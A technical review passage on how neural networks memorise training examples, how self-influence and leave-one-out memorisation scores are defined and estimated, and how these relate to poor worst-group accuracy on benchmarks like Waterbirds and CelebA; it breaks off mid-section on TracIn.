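# Memorised training examples, self-influence and poor accuracy on minority subgroups

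## Minority subgroups and the accuracy gap

A model memorises a training example when it fits that example's label using details that don't help with any other example. Large neural networks can memorise thousands of examples and still predict well on new data, but they tend to do badly on small subgroups. Several research teams suspect that the two are linked because the network learns a pattern that works for the majority and memorises the minority examples one by one, so it learns nothing that helps with new members of the minority. The usual measure of memorisation is self-influence, the effect of a training example on the model's prediction for that same example.

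The standard illustration is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird, such as a gull or pelican. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land.

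A group is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute, which in Waterbirds is the background. The four groups in Waterbirds are 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The two smallest groups, in which the bird is not on its usual background, are the minority groups. The counts come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), whose table swaps land and water.

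Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ that give the lowest average loss over the $n$ training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Every example has equal weight in this average, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of it. A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of the training images correctly and get all 240 minority images wrong.

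The background is a spurious feature, or shortcut, because it predicts the label in most of the training data but not in every group. The bird itself has the core features, which predict the label in every group. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds a third kind, example-specific features, which are details peculiar to one image, such as the arrangement of leaves behind a gull. An overparameterised network, one larger than it needs to be to reach zero training error, can use any of these features to fit an image, so perfect training accuracy doesn't show which ones it used. The test is accuracy on new images, measured separately for each group. The lowest of these figures is the worst-group accuracy.

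### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from a small number of datasets. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran 20 training methods on 12 of them and published the sizes below.

| Dataset | Task | Attribute | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 4,795 | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | Blond hair or not, in celebrity photographs | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 (0.9%) |
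| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 (0.7%) |
| CivilComments | Whether an online comment is toxic | Mention of any of eight demographic identities | 148,304 | 1,003 (0.7%) |
| MIMIC-CXR | Whether a chest X-ray shows no abnormality | Race and gender | 303,591 | 7,846 (2.6%) |

The smallest group in CelebA is blond men. In MultiNLI, it is entailed sentences with a negation word such as "never", because the sentences' writers tended to use negation for contradictions.

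These datasets differ in size and in how closely attribute and label are related. Yang and colleagues measured this relationship on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (each determines the other). Waterbirds scores 0.67, CelebA 0.11, and the other three 0.04 or less. An explanation based on a strong shortcut fits Waterbirds well, but is much less applicable to MIMIC-CXR, where the patient's race and gender barely predict the label.

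### The gap

Sagawa and colleagues trained standard networks by ERM in two ways: until they had fitted the training set, and for a small fixed number of passes through it (early stopping). The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Dataset | Training | Worst group, training set | Worst group, test set | Average, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | To convergence | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Waterbirds | Stopped early | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
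| CelebA | To convergence | 99.9 | 41.1 | 94.8 |
| CelebA | Stopped early | 14.2 | 25.0 | 94.6 |
| MultiNLI | To convergence | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| MultiNLI | Stopped early | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |

The rows for training to convergence show the problem in its usual form. The network classifies essentially every minority example correctly in training, does well on average in testing, and then fails on 34% to 59% of the new examples in its worst group. The average conceals this because the worst group is such a small part of it. (For Waterbirds, whose test set divides each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, the average weights the groups by their share of the training set.)

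The gap between training and test accuracy is larger for minority groups. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image network, on all four Waterbirds groups. In the majority groups, accuracy drops by at most 1.4 points from training to test. For landbirds on water it drops from 47.8% to 35.7%, and for waterbirds on land from 69.6% to 57.0%. One would expect this pattern if the network had memorised minority examples. But the network also misclassified more than half of the landbirds on water that it had trained on, and it cannot have memorised the labels of images it gets wrong. Memorisation could therefore account for the 12-point drop in that group, but not for the errors on training images, which are the larger part of the failure.

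### Why reported baselines disagree

The size of the gap varies widely between papers. For ERM on Waterbirds, Yang and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 69.1%, Bayat and colleagues report 66.4% or 72.6% depending on how they chose the model, and Idrissi and colleagues report 85.5%. *FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) gives 57.6% for Waterbirds and 69.1% for CelebA, but it mistakenly swaps the two figures from the benchmark it cites, by Yang and colleagues.

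Much of the real disagreement comes from model selection. Someone training by ERM still has to choose the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and when to stop, normally by comparing candidates on a separate validation set. Choosing by average accuracy takes almost no account of the minority. When Idrissi and colleagues chose by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels in the validation set, ERM's worst-group accuracy averaged 73.5% over four benchmarks. Without those labels, it fell by 15.6 points. Yang and colleagues found a substitute that needs no group labels, which is to stop training when accuracy on the worst *class* is highest. Across the methods they tested, this lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 5.0 on CelebA, compared with stopping at the ideal moment. Stopping when overall accuracy was highest lowered it by 7.2 and 18.6 points.

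The network's earlier training also affects worst-group accuracy. Nearly all these experiments begin with a network already trained on a large general collection of images. Using a vision transformer, Yang and colleagues obtained worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 51.2%, 69.9% and 82.7% with earlier collections of 1.2 million, 14 million and 3.6 billion images respectively, while the 56 waterbirds on land stayed the same.

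How much a new method appears to close the gap therefore depends partly on how well the baseline was tuned. Just Train Twice, which trains a second model with extra weight on the first one's mistakes, reached 85.6% on Waterbirds in tests by Idrissi and colleagues, while well-tuned ERM reached 85.5%. The same result would look like a large improvement if the baseline were 60%.

### Four kinds of unusual example

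*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between rare, hard and mislabelled examples, which discussions of memorisation often lump together, along with examples from minority groups. A rare example comes from a subpopulation with only a handful of members in the dataset. A hard example, which the paper calls "complex", comes from a part of the data that takes a more complicated model, or more examples, to learn. If a dataset mixes images of handwritten digits with photographs of animals and vehicles, the photographs are the hard examples, however many there are.

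Membership of a minority group depends only on label and attribute, so a minority example need not be one of a handful or hard to recognise. CelebA contains 1,387 blond men, and a pelican pasted onto a forest may still be a clear picture of a pelican. The word "atypical" properly describes an example that shares little with others of its label, either because it is rare or because its label is wrong. You et al. call minority examples atypical by definition, but a waterbird on land shares its core features with more than a thousand other waterbirds. It is atypical only for a model that relies on the background, which is part of what they set out to show.

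Common measures of an example's difficulty include how late in training the network learns it, how often the network's prediction for it flips during training, and whether that prediction changes when the example is left out of the training set. Maini and colleagues argue that all of these give similar values to examples that are difficult for different reasons. They propose training on half the data, continuing on the other half, and recording when the network forgets each example from the first half. The network forgets mislabelled examples quickly, rare ones slowly, and hard ones not at all. On a set of small photographs with 10% of the labels deliberately wrong, the time of forgetting separated mislabelled from correct examples with an AUC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), against 0.58 to 0.90 for measures based on the first round of training.

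Even so, when a network was trained to tell horses from aeroplanes, the examples it forgot earliest included horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds. These minority-group examples behaved like mislabelled ones.

### The memorisation explanation and its rivals

Bayat and colleagues give the clearest statement of the memorisation explanation. The network learns the spurious feature early because it is easy to learn and fits most of the data, but it still gets the minority examples wrong. If the network can remove those errors by using example-specific features, the training loss falls to zero and training no longer pushes it towards the core feature. On this account, a shortcut does limited harm without memorisation, because the remaining errors would eventually force the network to correct it. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization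 exacerbates spurious correlations*, had earlier used "memorizing" informally for the same behaviour, in which a network fits minority training points perfectly using patterns that do not generalise.

A simpler explanation is that there may be too few minority examples, since the smallest Waterbirds group has only 56 images. But the shortage is at least partly relative to the majority, because Idrissi and colleagues improved worst-group accuracy by randomly discarding examples from the larger groups until every group was as small as the smallest. On Waterbirds, this left 224 of the 4,795 images, and worst-group accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.1%. On CelebA, it rose from 79.7% to 85.6%. Balancing the groups also removes the shortcut, however, so these results don't settle whether memorisation causes the poor accuracy.

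Reliance on the shortcut may be enough to cause poor accuracy on the worst group, even without memorisation. The best evidence is the early-stopped networks in the table above. On Waterbirds, the network got 7.1% of the worst group right in training and 6.7% in testing, so it failed on new images when it had hardly fitted the training images, let alone memorised them. The network trained to convergence, which is when memorisation should set in, had a higher worst-group test accuracy of 60.0%. The 2020 study by Sagawa and colleagues likewise found that ERM does badly on the worst group whether or not the network is overparameterised. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that using a shortcut can improve average performance on data like the training data.

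Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, cite evidence that ERM produces adequate features for minority groups too, and that retraining only the network's last layer on balanced data removes much of its dependence on the shortcut. If so, the network had already learned the core feature, but its final layer gave that feature too little weight. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that memorisation stops the network from learning the core feature. However, Yang and colleagues saw an average gain of 8.1 points from rebalancing the final classifier on datasets dominated by a spurious correlation, and none where the main problem was an under-represented attribute.

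Label noise is the remaining possibility. Real groups can differ in how many of their labels are wrong, as Sagawa and colleagues noted in 2020. Suppose annotators labelled light brown hair as blond more often for men than for women. Wrong labels in the test set would lower the measured accuracy for blond men however good the model was. The network could fit wrong labels in the training set only by memorising them. The labelling errors would therefore cause both heavy memorisation and poor accuracy in the same group.

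## What memorisation and self-influence measure

Most of this research measures memorisation with a score that comes from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. It compares models trained on a whole dataset with models trained on the same dataset minus one example. If only the models trained on that example give it its training label, they have memorised the label. For a training algorithm $A$, a dataset $S$ and an example $i$ with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$, the memorisation score is

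$$\operatorname{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

Here $h$ is a trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the dataset without example $i$. The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the initial weights, because two networks trained on the same data can classify an image differently. Suppose we train 100 networks with a photograph of a pelican in a forest and 100 without it. If 95 of the networks trained with the photograph classify it as a waterbird, and 20 of the networks trained without it do, the score is 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. Doing this for every example would take an enormous number of training runs, so researchers normally estimate the score with methods that need less compute.

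The score can range from −1 to 1. A negative score would mean that training on an example made the model less likely to get it right, which Feldman expects to be rare. There is no agreed cut-off for calling an example memorised. Feldman suggests 0.5 as a possible threshold, while Feldman and Zhang treat 0.25 as significant in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). The share of a dataset that counts as memorised therefore depends on the threshold.

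### Self-influence and cross-influence

Feldman and Zhang extend the same comparison to pairs of examples. The influence of training example $i$ on example $j$ is

$$\operatorname{infl}(A,S,i,j) = \Pr_{h\sim A(S)}[h(x_j)=y_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h\sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_j)=y_j]$$

When $i=j$, this is self-influence, and it equals the memorisation score. When $i$ and $j$ are different examples, it is cross-influence, and $j$ may come from the training set or the test set. A positive value means training on $i$ makes the model more accurate on $j$. For instance, the pelican in the forest might have positive cross-influence on other waterbirds in forests, and slightly negative cross-influence on landbirds in forests if it weakens the model's association between forests and landbirds.

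### Accuracy, probability and loss

Feldman's score depends only on whether each prediction is right or wrong. Other papers use the probability that the model gives the correct label, or its loss on the example. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) states the definition for any performance measure and notes that a loss needs the opposite sign, because a lower loss is better. With the signs below, a positive value always means that training on the example improved the model's performance on it.

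| Version | Quantity averaged over training runs | Subtraction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Whether the prediction matches the label | With − without | −1 to 1 |
| Probability | Probability given to the label | With − without | −1 to 1 |
| Loss | Loss on the example | Without − with | No limit |

The three versions can give different values for the same example. In a task with two classes, if training on an example raises the probability of its label from 0.55 to 0.99, the prediction is right with or without that training. The accuracy version therefore gives 0, while the probability version gives 0.44 and the loss version 0.59 (using the usual logarithmic loss). In a task with many classes, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives 0.01 in the probability version but 4.6 in the loss version. The loss version can therefore be large for an example that the model still gets wrong.

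Some papers use a rate of change instead of a difference. Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, calculate how fast the label's probability falls as the example's weight in training decreases slightly. This rate can exceed 1, and one film review in their data scored 14.83. The sign can also differ between papers. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, measure the effect of removing an example, but note that statisticians usually define influence as the effect of adding weight to it.

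### Reading high and low scores

Feldman's definition can be rearranged so that the score equals the error rate of models trained without the example minus the error rate of models trained with it. A score near 1 has only one explanation, but a score near 0 has two:

| Correct after training with it | Correct after training without it | Score | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always | Almost never | Near 1 | The rest of the data does not support the label |
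| Nearly always | Nearly always | Near 0 | Other examples are enough to predict the label |
| Almost never | Almost never | Near 0 | The model never fits the example |

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the example of a picture of a cat labelled "chair". A network can fit this label only if the picture is in its training set, because no other picture would lead it to call that cat a chair. A correctly labelled pelican in a forest could have just as high a memorisation score if the network relies on the background. Feldman and Zhang found that about 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had estimated scores of at least 0.3. Those with scores near 1 were a mix of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled images.

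Cross-influence can help separate useful examples from mislabelled ones. Usynin and colleagues say both have high self-influence, but only a useful example substantially improves the prediction for at least one test example. This check depends on the test set containing a similar example, which is less likely for a very small group.

The two explanations for a score near 0 are also easy to confuse. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) applies Feldman's definition to text, using the share of tokens that a model predicts correctly. Scores peaked for documents of intermediate difficulty. The hardest documents, many of them badly formatted or in foreign languages, had low scores because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them. The same may be true of the landbirds on water that You and colleagues' network misclassified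 even in training. If other training runs also fail on those images, the images' scores will be near 0, although the network has learned nothing useful about them. Reporting both probabilities is therefore better than reporting only the difference.

### Average scores, overfitting and the gap

Feldman proves that the average memorisation score equals the gap between training and test accuracy, when both are averaged over random draws of the dataset. The reason is simple: to a model trained without example $i$, that example is the same as a new one. (Strictly, the test accuracy is that of a model trained on one example fewer, which rarely matters.)

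The same argument applies within a group if its training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so it gives a rough estimate of the average score in groups whose accuracy is known. For the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence, the gap in the worst group implies an average score of about 0.40 on Waterbirds and 0.59 on CelebA. For the network that You and colleagues tested on Waterbirds, the average should be about 0.12 in the two minority groups and at most 0.014 in the majority groups.

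When a network gets every training example in a group right, the group's average memorisation score equals its test error. A high average score for minority examples then shows only that the network does badly on new minority examples, not that memorisation causes the errors. Showing that it does requires other evidence, such as whether accuracy improves when training makes memorisation harder.

Scores for individual examples contain information that the average gap leaves out. A gap of 10 points could mean that a tenth of the examples have a score of 1 and the rest 0, or that every example has a score of 0.1. This is one reason Usynin and colleagues reject the older practice of defining memorisation as overfitting, measured by the average gap.

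"Overfitting" can also mean that performance on new data gets worse as training continues. This differs from memorisation, because a model can memorise examples while its test accuracy is still rising. Feldman argues that memorising some rare examples can be necessary for the best test accuracy. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy on new text began to fall after about 5 of the 60 passes through the data, while total memorisation grew throughout.

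### Why clusters have low self-influence

The memorisation score removes one example and leaves all the similar ones in place. Ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, shows how much this matters. Suppose that $k$ identical training examples have a target of 1 and a single feature, equal to 1, that no other example has. The model's prediction for each of them is the weight $w$ on that feature. With a penalty of 0.1, training minimises

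$$k(1-w)^2 + 0.1\,w^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{k}{k+0.1}$$

Removing one of the examples changes the model's prediction for it by

$$\frac{k}{k+0.1}-\frac{k-1}{k-1+0.1}=\frac{0.1}{(k+0.1)(k-0.9)}$$

Self-influence is 0.909 for a single example, 0.043 for one of a pair and 0.001 for one of ten. In every case the model fits the examples closely using a feature that doesn't help with the rest of the training set. But when there are several copies, each has almost no self-influence, because the others are enough to maintain the feature's weight.

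Members of a real group are seldom identical, so a second version of the example gives each member another feature of its own, also equal to 1. The model can then fit each member partly through what the group shares and partly through that member's own feature. The table shows how much the prediction for an example changes in each version.

| Size of group | Identical members, remove one | Identical members, remove all | Members with their own feature, remove one |
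|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.909 | 0.952 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.952 | 0.492 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.980 | 0.199 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.990 | 0.100 |
| 50 | 0.00004 | 0.998 | 0.020 |
| 500 | 0.0000004 | 1.000 | 0.002 |

With individual features, self-influence falls roughly in proportion to group size instead of almost disappearing at two or three members, though it still becomes small in a large group.

Statisticians call this problem masking. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes it as one outlier hiding the effect of another, and traces the discussion back to work by Hampel in 1974 and by Belsley and co-authors in 1980. A common remedy is to remove several examples at once, as *Multiple Influential Point Detection in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2016) proposes.

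Influence functions estimate the effect of removing training examples without retraining the model. Koh and colleagues tested how well they predict the effect of removing whole groups of similar examples, using logistic regression and groups that made up 0.25% to 25% of the training set. The predicted effects were generally too small, but they ranked the groups in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The ridge example is therefore an extreme case. The separate effects of removing each of its ten copies add up to 0.011, while removing all ten changes the prediction by 0.990.

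Clusters also break the link between a group's average score and its gap between training and test accuracy, because that link depends on examples being drawn independently. Suppose a minority group contains ten photographs of the same pelican. A network could learn to recognise that bird and fit all ten, each with low self-influence, but fail on every new pelican in a forest. If a group's average score is far below its gap, two likely reasons are this kind of clustering and a difference between the training and test images.

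### Near-duplicates and verbatim recall

Clusters are common in the data used to train language models because text is often repeated. In research on these models, however, "memorisation" often means verbatim recall, where a model reproduces a passage from its training data. Label memorisation is different, because a network can memorise that a particular photograph shows a waterbird without being able to reproduce any of the image.

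Evidence of verbatim recall also needs a comparison. The memorisation score compares different models on the same example. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, instead test one model on text from its training data and similar text from outside it. They gave the language model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them exactly for ten tokens. Exact continuations were about 24% as common for passages outside the training data as for passages in it. Some exact matches therefore happen only because the next words are predictable.

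Repetition has opposite effects on the two measures. A model is more likely to reproduce a passage that occurs often in its training data, but removing one copy of that passage makes less difference. Zhang and colleagues found about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in a training set of 2 million. Among these, the correlation between an article's memorisation score and its number of near-duplicates was −0.39.

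Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured both effects in one experiment. They used 1,500 question-and-answer records to train GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model. Of these, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 sets of five, each with an original answer and four copies in which one token had changed. To estimate influence, they trained 1,000 models on random halves of the records and used the loss version of the definition.

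| Average | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence | 1.410 | 0.495 |
| Overlap between generated and true answer (BLEU, 1 = identical) | 0.070 | 0.363 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

The records with near-duplicates had about a third of the self-influence, yet the model reproduced their answers much more closely. Meeus and colleagues call these records "(near-)extractable", which slightly overstates how well the model reproduced them. In one example, about the origin of the name "Chilean sea bass", the model repeated most of the training answer but gave the wrong inventor and date.

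Self-influence fell much less here than it did for a group of five identical examples in the ridge calculation. One reason is that each model trained on only half the records, so some models that lacked a record also lacked most of its near-duplicates. Training on a random half of the examples would likewise raise the ridge figure for a group of five from 0.005 to 0.076. The near-duplicates were also imperfect substitutes for one another because some of their tokens had been changed.

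Meeus and colleagues propose measuring the influence of every training example on a given example, not just its self-influence. If a record is unique, one value is much larger than the rest, but if it has near-duplicates, several values are similar and the ratio of the largest to the second largest is close to 1. They looked for low ratios among 20,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Among images with above-median self-influence, the one with the lowest ratio had a self-influence of 0.6680, and another image, visibly a near-duplicate, had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

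Low scores for duplicates are a serious fault for anyone worried about a model leaking private text. But Usynin and colleagues report an argument that insensitivity to duplicates makes leave-one-out influence suitable for measuring the memorisation of rare examples, since a passage with many copies is not rare.

### Subgroups of 5, 50 and 500 examples

Minority groups fall between unique examples and duplicates, and their size affects how to interpret the scores. In a group of five, the model has only four other members to learn from when predicting each example. If the five have little in common, each may have a score near 1, but if they are photographs of the same scene, all five may have low scores. A low average in such a small group is hard to interpret without checking for near-duplicates.

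A group of 50 is about the size of the smallest group in Waterbirds, the 56 images of waterbirds on land. High scores throughout that group would mean that, for each image, the 55 similar ones barely helped the network classify it, which is good evidence that the network fitted the images one by one. Low scores are harder to interpret, because the network may have learned to recognise waterbirds on any background, learned a separate pattern for these images, or never fitted them.

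The estimated average score for CelebA's 1,387 blond men is about 0.59, although the ridge example suggests that scores should be low in a group of 500 or more. The ridge example, however, has no majority pulling the prediction the other way. If that estimate is right, training on more than a thousand other blond men did little to help the network classify most of these men, although wrong labels may account for some of the high scores. A large group lowers its members' self-influence only if the network fits them through something they share.

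The full distribution of influence could show what that shared feature is. If a waterbird on land gets most of its support from waterbirds on water, the network is probably using the bird itself. If the support comes only from other waterbirds on land, the network may have learned a pattern specific to that group. However, each of a thousand images may contribute too little to measure. In their language-model experiments, Zhang and colleagues could see no relationship between documents when the estimated influence was below 0.02.

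Removing many members of the group at once avoids this problem. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. A model trained without two of the many circles still classifies those two correctly, but a model trained without one of the few stars misclassifies that star. Only removing all the circles would show how much the model's predictions for circles depend on training on circles.

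## How memorisation and influence scores are computed

Feldman and Zhang calculate that computing memorisation scores directly from the definition takes a number of training runs proportional to $n/\sigma^2$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $\sigma$ is the acceptable standard deviation of the estimates. For 50,000 examples and a standard deviation below 0.1, this comes to millions of runs. Researchers therefore either train a few thousand networks and reuse each one for every example, or they retrain nothing and work from gradients. (The gradient of an example's loss is the list of rates at which that loss changes as each parameter of the network changes.)

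### Retraining on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang draw $t$ random subsets of the training set, each containing $m$ of the $n$ examples, and train one network on each subset. Every example is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same networks serve for all the examples. If $h_k$ is the network trained on subset $I_k$, the estimate for example $i$ is

$$\widetilde{\operatorname{mem}}_m(i)=\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\in I_k]-\Pr_k[h_k(x_i)=y_i\mid i\notin I_k]$$

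The method needs only the data and a training procedure, so it works for any kind of model. The number of runs depends on the accuracy required and not on the size of the dataset. Feldman and Zhang used subsets of 70%, with 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and 2,000 for ImageNet. Their bound on the expected squared error is

$$\frac{1}{qt}+\frac{1}{(1-q)t}+\frac{e^{-qt/16}}{2}$$

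where $q$ is the smaller of $m/n$ and $1-m/n$. The typical error is therefore at most 0.035 with 4,000 networks and 0.049 with 2,000.

With only a few networks, the estimates are very rough. Suppose we train ten networks, six with a certain photograph in their training data and four without it. All six classify the photograph correctly, and so does one of the other four. The estimated score is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, but it would have been 0.5 if one more of those four had been right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two proportions, calculated by Newcombe's method, runs from 0.15 to 0.95. If we had trained 4,000 networks, 1,200 of them without the photograph, and the accuracies were still 100% and 25%, the interval would be 0.73 to 0.77.

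Using too few networks can also create false differences between groups. Suppose that networks classify a photograph correctly 90% of the time whether or not they trained on it, so that its true score is 0. With six networks that trained on it and four that didn't, the estimate has a 20% chance of reaching 0.25, which Feldman and Zhang treat as significant memorisation. If networks classify the photograph correctly 99% of the time, the chance is only 4%. A group of the harder photographs would then seem to contain five times as many memorised examples as a group of the easier ones, although neither group contains any.

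Larger subsets bring the estimate closer to the original score, but leave fewer networks trained without any given example. A 70% subset of Waterbirds would contain about 39 of the 56 images of waterbirds on land. A network trained without one of these images would also lack about 30% of the others, which probably raises the scores in such a small group.

The scores are repeatable when they are computed from thousands of networks. On CIFAR-100, two separate sets of 2,000 networks gave almost the same memorisation scores, and networks of different designs agreed well if their accuracy was similar. Cross-influence was less stable. The two sets gave 1,095 and 1,062 strongly influential pairs of images, and about 82% of each list was also in the other.

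To save computation, Feldman and Zhang also tried training one network on all of CIFAR-100, keeping its features fixed, and retraining only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 images with scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099. The fixed features came from a network that had trained on every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's data removed little of its influence. Feldman and Zhang conclude that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. A held-out prediction is therefore reliable only if no layer of the network has trained on the example.

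Other studies save compute by training fewer networks or leaving out fewer examples. *Memorization in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains only two networks, both on the same 80% of the data. One also trains on the 10% being studied, and the other on a different 10% so that the training sets are the same size. A single pair can't separate the effect of an example from the effect of the random seed, though averaging over many examples helps. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) leaves out only the hardest 5% of the training examples, presuming that the rest are not memorised or differ little. In a comparison of subgroups, this method would measure most examples in a hard subgroup and almost none in an easy one.

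When the score is computed from loss, a few examples can also dominate a group's average. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) trained 100 networks, each on an 80% subset of the training data, to add handwritten digits, one of which was rare. Scores for examples containing the rare digit averaged 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38.

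### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining by working from a single trained network. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, set out the derivation, which comes from robust statistics. It begins by giving example $i$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training loss, with $z_j$ standing for the input and label of example $j$:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\ell(\theta;z_j)+\epsilon\,\ell(\theta;z_i)$$

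At the minimum, the gradient of this expression is zero:

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\nabla\ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon;z_j)+\epsilon\,\nabla\ell(\hat\theta_\epsilon;z_i)=0$$

Differentiating with respect to $\epsilon$, and then setting $\epsilon$ to zero, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}+g_i=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the example's loss, and $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around the minimum. Removing the example is the same as setting $\epsilon$ to $-1/n$, which moves the parameters by about $H^{-1}g_i/n$. Multiplying this movement by the example's own gradient gives the estimated rise in its loss:

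$$\text{self-influence}_i\approx\frac1n\,g_i^\top H^{-1}g_i$$

The estimate is large when the example has a large gradient in a direction that few other examples constrain. Replacing the first $g_i$ with the gradient of a different example gives cross-influence.

The formula treats the removal of an example as a small change. This approximation is poor for an isolated example, as the earlier ridge regression with $k$ identical examples and a penalty of 0.1 shows. The table compares the influence-function estimate, $0.1/(k+0.1)^2$, with the true fall in the prediction when one of the examples is removed.

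| Identical examples | True effect | Estimate | Estimate with damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 0.043 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.023 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0009 |

The estimate is nearly right for one of ten examples but eleven times too small for a single example. The error grows when the model fits the data more closely. If the penalty is 0.001 instead of 0.1, the true effect for a single example rises to 0.999, but the estimate falls to 0.001. The estimate falls because an example that the model fits almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero. After training to near-zero loss, an influence function can therefore give low values to the examples that the network has memorised most completely.

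The last column of the table shows the effect of damping, which adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. The Hessian of a neural network often has directions with zero or negative curvature, so $H^{-1}$ may not exist or may give meaningless results. The usual remedy is to replace $H$ with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$, an approximation whose curvature is never negative for the usual losses, and invert $G+\lambda I$. But damping has the most effect in directions with little curvature, where only one or two examples determine the parameters, so strong damping can hide the kind of memorisation the score is meant to detect. In the table, where each example contributes 1 to the curvature and the damping is also 1, the estimate falls by 48% for a single example but by only 9% for one of ten.

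The other difficulty is the size of the matrix. ResNet-50 has about 25.5 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 650 trillion entries. There are three common ways round this:

- **Iteration.** The LiSSA algorithm starts from $r_0=v$, where $v$ is the gradient, and repeats $r_s=v+(I-\alpha(G+\lambda I))\,r_{s-1}$ with a small constant $\alpha$. The result approaches $(G+\lambda I)^{-1}v/\alpha$, and the algorithm never has to store the matrix. It is slow where the curvature is low. In a direction where $\alpha(G+\lambda I)$ equals 0.01, 36% of the error remains after 100 steps. Self-influence also needs a separate calculation for each training example, because each has its own gradient.
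- **Factorisation.** EK-FAC treats each layer separately and builds its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. After this step, each further example is cheap. Zhu and Cangelosi argue that EK-FAC is more accurate than LiSSA for large models, but their error bound assumes that EK-FAC finds the directions of curvature exactly and gets only their sizes wrong.
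- **The last layer only.** Keeping the earlier layers fixed makes the matrix small enough to invert directly. But it also leaves out the layers in which Feldman and Zhang found most of the memorisation.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proposed TracIn, a method that needs neither retraining nor a Hessian. TracIn tracks the loss during training and attributes each fall to the example the network was training on at the time. A training step on example $i$ moves the parameters by $-\eta g_i$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$. To a first approximation, this lowers the loss on example $j$ by $\eta\,g_i\cdot g_j$. For self-influence, the two gradients are the same, so their dot product is the gradient's squared length.

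Because tracking every step is impractical, the usual version adds up these values at a few checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training:

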